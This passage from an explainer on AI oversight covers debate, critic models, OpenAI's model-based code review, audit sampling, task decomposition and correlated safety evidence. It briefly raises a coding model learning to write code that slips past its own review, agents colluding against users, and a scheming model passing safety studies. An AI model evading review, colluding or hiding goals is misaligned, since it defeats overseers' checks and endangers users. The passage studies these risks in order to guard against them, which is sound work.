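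Debate may also become less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. For a given gap in ability between overseer and system, debate succeeded most often, but all four games did worse as the system grew stronger.

A second model can also write a critique without a reply from the first. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested this with CriticGPT, a model that comments on code. CriticGPT caught substantially more deliberately inserted bugs than experienced human contractors did. A critic can help even if it is the weaker model. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), comments from a weaker model raised a stronger model's success rate on its first attempt from 71.67% to 75%. But with the worst comments, the strong model did slightly worse after 16 attempts than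 with no critic. This experiment tested how critiques affect a model, and people may respond to them differently.

### OpenAI's reviews of its own code

The largest practical example is at OpenAI, where a model reviews every pull request (a proposed change to shared code). *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. By October 2025, the system was also reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

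These figures show that the reviewer often points to something worth changing, but they don't measure how much it misses. Some of the 64% of pull requests without a comment may contain serious bugs. A change made after a comment doesn't prove that there was a bug, and an author may ignore a good comment. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz (2025) recalled several times when she thought a comment was wrong and found out it was right only after investigating for an hour.

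The reviewer could report far more possible problems, but many would be false alarms, and programmers would stop reading. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want it to report a problem only if the expected benefit is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0

Suppose checking a comment takes an hour and a false alarm wastes another half hour through distraction and lost trust. If missing the bug would waste ten hours, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 14% chance of being right. If missing it would waste 100 hours, a 1.5% chance is enough. If missing it would waste only half an hour, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right.

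The reviewer found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could run code and search the whole codebase than when it saw only the proposed change. A critic of a book summary would probably also do better with the whole novel than with one passage. Even with much less compute than was used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. But as the researchers reduced its compute, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

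The same model writes and reviews the code, so it might learn to write code that gets past its own review. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often review comments lead to changes in AI-written and human-written code. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. They also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

### Random, risk-weighted and adversarial selection

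A reviewer can choose nodes at random, give risky or important nodes a higher chance of selection, or let an opposing model choose.

| Selection | Cost | Errors it finds | What the reviewer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Only the person's checks, but many of them if errors are rare | Common errors of any kind | That the draw is random and the worker can't change the results afterwards |
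| Risk-weighted | The checks, plus an estimate of the risk at each node | Errors where the estimate is high | That the estimates reflect how likely errors are and how much harm they would do |
| Adversarial | A second model's search of the whole tree, then very few checks | Single decisive errors, if the second model can locate them | That the second model can find errors and has a reason to report them |

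Risk-weighted selection is useful when someone knows which parts of a task matter most. Trębacz suggests reviewing riskier parts of a code base more strictly. OpenAI's LASER method uses classifiers and reasoning models to pick out the most valuable data for safety evaluations. If every node has a known, nonzero chance of selection, developers can still correct the training rewards by dividing each one by that node's chance. They usually can't do this when an opposing model chooses the node, because they don't know how likely it was to choose any other node.

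Random checks and checks of nodes flagged by a critic work well together. Suppose a reviewer has time for ten checks in a tree of 220 nodes, one of which contains a decisive error, and a critic flags five nodes that include the faulty one half of the time. Ten random checks find the error about 5% of the time. Checking the five flagged nodes and five random others finds it about 51% of the time.

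The random checks also maintain some incentive for accurate work on nodes the critic doesn't flag, and they are the only way to learn what the critic misses. They find these errors slowly, though. If one in 200 unflagged nodes is bad, five random checks per book will find an error about once every 40 books.

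## Errors that checks of single subtasks do not find

Random audits and critics both look for a bad node, but an answer can be wrong even when every node would pass a local check. A local check compares a node's result only with that node's input. That input may lack something essential, small losses may add up across levels, the split may have left out a question, or the last step may combine sound results badly.

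### Missing context

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that the request is for a dance. Wu and colleagues trained a model that worked on one short passage at a time, and it wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage". A checker who saw only that passage and didn't know the novel would have had no reason to object. In Chen and colleagues' theory of random checks, this node wouldn't count as wrong, because a person given the same input might well say the same thing. So a reviewer could check every node in the tree and still miss the mistake.

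Both the model and the checker need the additional text. A current model can read the whole novel and correctly write "dance", but a checker who sees only the passage may reject that answer. If developers train on that judgment, they teach the model to write "marriage".

Mysteries cause a similar difficulty. Suppose chapter 2 mentions that the gardener has lost his gloves, which turns out to matter in chapter 30. Labellers in the book project marked summaries down for including trivial details, so a summary that mentioned the gloves would probably have scored worse than one that left them out. Wu and colleagues were also concerned about themes that build up gradually, such as love or resentment. Each sign of resentment may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, even though resentment is a major theme of the book.

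One remedy is to let checkers consult the source, as in the design Wu and colleagues would have preferred. But nothing in the dance summary looked contradictory or confusing, so a labeller might not have thought to look anything up until a later summary showed that the heroine wasn't engaged.

Another remedy is the more flexible splitting that Christiano wanted, which a model could learn. Wu and colleagues outline such a system, in which the model requests one subtask at a time, so that each can depend on the answers to earlier ones. After the last chapter of a mystery, for example, the model could request a subtask to find earlier passages that mention the gardener's gloves.

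The researchers tried a simple form of this by adding a question about the book to the instructions at every node. They judged that the final summaries correctly answered 29 out of 100 questions, compared with 10 when the model summarized without knowing the question. However, the model had to run the whole tree again for each question, and many of the questions seemed to be about a different book from the one in the data set. The same method might bring out a slow build-up of resentment, but only if somebody thought to ask about it, since a model told to look for resentment would be more likely to keep a cold remark at breakfast.

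### Small errors add up

If each of the 220 nodes in a book's tree has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99^220 ≈ 11%.

A reviewer who audited ten of these nodes would find no errors about 90% of the time. The error rate would have to be about one in 2,100 nodes for the whole tree to have a 90% chance of containing no errors.

Information can be lost even when no summary contains an outright mistake. Suppose that each summary keeps 90% of what mattered in its input. Each would be rated well when checked on its own, but after four levels only 0.9^4, or about 66%, would be left. Such losses probably help explain why whole-book summaries got lower ratings than summaries at any single level. Incoherent summaries lower in the tree also made labellers' judgments higher up less consistent.

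Repeating each step and taking a vote can greatly reduce the error rate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. When the reasoning models of the time tried to write out a complete solution, they usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed with more.

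In the researchers' system, called MAKER, each call to a model produces a single move. The prompt gives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The system repeats the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

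p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. If the error rate were exactly one in 1,000, requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and requiring a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. They required a lead of three, and the system made no errors. By the same formula, requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance of an error-free book tree from 11% to 98%.

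The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks don't need many more votes per step. But the steps have to be small. At an error rate of 1% per move, a model that wrote 500 moves at once would get them all right less than 1% of the time, and the votes would almost never agree.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. To make errors less correlated, Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. About one in ten of the overlong answers was wrong. Discarding both kinds of answer reduced the number of moves for which the first two votes were both wrong, although one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

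Voting requires answers that a program can compare. A program can check whether two copies of a model move the same disk, but two good summaries of a passage may have hardly a sentence in common. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could decide whether two answers mean the same thing. This might work for narrow questions, such as who killed the colonel.

Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. When the input misleads most of the copies, voting makes the answer worse. Suppose that 40% of the copies correctly read the *Pride and Prejudice* passage as a request for a dance and 60% read it as a proposal. If a reading needs a lead of three votes to win, the right one wins only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to less than 2%.

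Each prompt in the puzzle contained everything the model needed for the next move. Prompts for copying figures from forms or comparing invoices with orders often contain everything needed too. Meyerson and colleagues call such work execution and distinguish it from insight, which includes coming up with the strategy. They supplied the strategy and left tasks that require insight to future work.

### A question that the split left out

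Imagine the climate report from the beginning has a node on the cost of planting forests, another on the cost of growing crops for fuel, and so on for 20 interventions, but no node on whether the interventions compete for the same land. Every answer may be right, and the report may still recommend more forests and fuel crops than there is room for. Audits and voting can't catch this error because they apply only to nodes that exist. Someone who checks the composition task might notice the gap, but only by thinking of a question that appears nowhere in the input.

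Experiments with people have shown how easily such errors go unnoticed, and how hard it is to divide thinking into self-contained pieces. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems in relay. Each had ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem before. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports that the players started 40 problems and solved four. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. On one problem, a faulty line of code survived a chain of 41 players because it was hard to understand enough of the program in ten minutes to find the fault. One participant recalled making the most progress when the notes set out a next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

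The relay doesn't show that such problems can't be split. The players spread 48 hours of work thinly over the 40 problems and had little chance to develop good strategies. Goldhaber and Evans could not tell whether the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software.

Ought, a non-profit research organization that contributed ideas to the relay, studied splitting complex thinking into small, self-contained tasks, which it called factored cognition. It first had people split the work of answering a question, but any task of interesting complexity required an extremely large tree of subtasks. In March 2019 it switched to splitting the work of judging answers.

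Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new design. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts who could read the whole review proposed different answers, and one was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started a new round, in which a different judge chose between the two experts' answers to that question. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where.

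After several months, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. The trees of subtasks had become too large again. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the main question. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, as in debate. It also found that people made avoidable mistakes regardless of training, so several people would have to do each subtask and vote.

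In the next, simpler experiment, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Other people judged the steps one at a time, usually without having seen the rest of the argument. If any step looked weak, the claim counted as false.

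| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | All claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 42% | 91% | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the best rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and did so separately for each row. Under another reasonable rule, only about 60% of the claims accepted in the last row were true. The differences between the last two rows are too small to show that the extra level helped.

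Under that other rule, the judges accepted nine false claims. In eight cases, they did not notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached a worldwide audience despite a ban in China. The supporting claims covered the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism, and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. None showed that the reviewer was pleased about the politics in particular, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation cannot show that evidence is missing.

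Some judges also lacked context, as the book model did. Quotations that called a film's characters "kids" and "brats" were used to support a claim that the film was about high-school activists. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short quotation.

The judges also rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. Errors in building the trees contributed to eight of these rejections. Requiring every step to pass also makes rejections likely, since a claim with four sound steps passes only 52% of the time if judges accept each step 85% of the time.

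Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019, and which tasks people can split remains an open question. The reviews were about a page long, the arguments had about four steps, and Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the evidence for them. The failures may have come from splitting itself, or from unclear instructions, poorly chosen claims and the ban on objections in the expert's own words. Ought proposed lifting that ban, which would at least let the expert say that nothing in the argument supports a particular point.

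In later work with language models, Ought tested each split on questions with known answers. *Iterated Decomposition* describes how developers start with almost no splitting, look for the subtasks responsible for wrong answers, refine those subtasks and try again. If the final answer is wrong but the answer to every subtask is right, the split may be missing a subtask. This method can improve a split for a type of question that people will ask many times, but it needs examples with known answers.

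Meyerson and colleagues have also begun to let models propose ways of splitting a task and vote on them, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. Voting can identify the best of the proposed splits, but it can't add a question that all of them left out.

If two people split the same task into questions separately, comparing their lists gives a rough estimate of how many questions both missed. Suppose one lists 20 questions, the other lists 18, and 15 are on both lists. The second person found 15 of the first person's 20 questions, or 75%. If that person also found 75% of all the relevant questions, there are 18/0.75 = 24 in total. The two lists together contain 23, so both people missed about one. The estimate will be too low if both people tend to overlook the same things, as two copies of one model probably do.

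### Sound findings and a wrong conclusion

Even a complete set of correct results can lead to a bad outcome if the model combines them badly. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. The agent has to ask each guest for their preferences, find a restaurant that suits everyone and book a table. It can do each subtask properly but in the wrong order, booking a table at every restaurant anyone mentions before it works out which one they all like.

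Anyone who reads this plan will see the problem, but some plans are too long or complex for people to read. For these, Mai and colleagues propose having a model split the task into parts that people, or an AI of about human ability, can judge. They hope that a model trained to produce good parts will also combine them well. They call this the "part-to-complete generalization" hypothesis and have not tested it. To make this generalization more likely, they suggest allowing only simple ways of combining results and having someone judge a summary of the whole plan.

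They also advise against making the subtasks too simple, because more of the difficulty then lies in combining the parts. Meyerson and colleagues instead recommend splitting a task as finely as possible. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because tasks differ in how much combining their parts need. In the Towers of Hanoi, for example, each move follows from the position before it, and the moves need no further combining. Very small steps seem sensible for that kind of task, but riskier for a report whose conclusion depends on weighing many findings against one another.

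Findings are especially difficult to weigh when each is uncertain. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next, more capable model is safe. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, argue that this could produce a convincing but false safety assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. They imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the new model isn't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, a flaw in that theory could make them all misleading.

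A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the new model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe. A safe model passes every study, and an unsafe one has a 20% chance of passing any given study. If the studies are independent, an unsafe model passes all ten with a probability of

0.2^10 ≈ 0.0000001,

so after ten passes the risk that the model is unsafe is about one in ten million.

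Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case an unsafe model passes every study. If the theory is right, an unsafe model has a one in nine chance of passing each study, independently of the others. Each study by itself is exactly as reliable as before, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. But an unsafe model now passes all ten with a probability of

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^10 ≈ 0.1,

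and the risk after ten passes is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Two independent studies would have brought it down to 4%. Adding a hundred more papers based on the same theory would leave it at 9%.

A local check of each paper would find nothing wrong, because each one correctly reports a 20% chance of missing an unsafe model. The mistake is to multiply these chances together when the papers share an assumption. This is simple to correct if somebody has noticed the assumption. In Li and colleagues' form of debate, for example, a measuring method that many papers share becomes a separate claim with a large weight. But people seldom write down an assumption that nobody in their field questions. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. Later experiments and theories corrected this error, but a false safety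 assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

AI research will probably have more hidden dependencies between papers than human research, because copies of one model share the same training. Some dependencies involve whole groups of papers, so a reviewer who compares only two papers at a time won't find them.

Bowkis and colleagues mention a possible aid, the Bayesian belief network, which is a diagram of how the probability of each claim depends on others. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that reviewers have fewer results to check and combine. To test how much information the new studies preserve, a second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from them alone. Asking an agent to pick the most important papers would be easier, but reviewers would have to trust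 its choice.

The paper presents an argument but no experiments, so it doesn't show how strong the correlations are in practice. The researchers propose measuring how well agents and non-experts combine related evidence, using research problems that people solved after the models' training cutoff.

### Why splitting can still work

Companies and governments routinely split large jobs successfully. Meyerson and colleagues note that about a billion people across hundreds of suppliers contribute to making an iPhone. Most of these people could not explain how the phone works. This is good evidence that people can divide very hard work into pieces that individuals can manage.

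Human collaboration is weaker evidence that checking the pieces is enough. Goldhaber and Evans point out that in most real collaborations everybody knows what the team is trying to achieve, while factored cognition requires subtasks that make sense to someone who doesn't know the overall goal. An engineer who knows that a part is for a phone can object that it will overheat in a pocket. Manufacturers also test the finished product. In Goldhaber and Evans's example of how people split the job of creating an electric car, one subtask is to test the car for safety. No equivalent test of a report on economic policy can be done in an afternoon.

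Local checks still remove some errors. If 2% of the nodes in a tree of 220 are wrong, and local checks would reveal half of these errors, then checking every node and repairing the errors found reduces the average number of errors from 4.4 to 2.2. Despite their doubts, Bowkis and colleagues consider splitting useful as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. They regard how often this is true in safety research as an open question.

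Splitting a task can also limit the harm a model could do. Meyerson and colleagues argue that an agent with a tiny task and little information is easier to confine and audit, and that running several agents independently on each step makes it harder for them to work together against their users. Small models can do much of this work, so developers may not need to give their most capable models access to the whole task.

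Occasionally checking a few whole outputs can show how much the local checks miss, as it did in the book project. Developers of other systems can do the same, especially on questions whose answers they already know.
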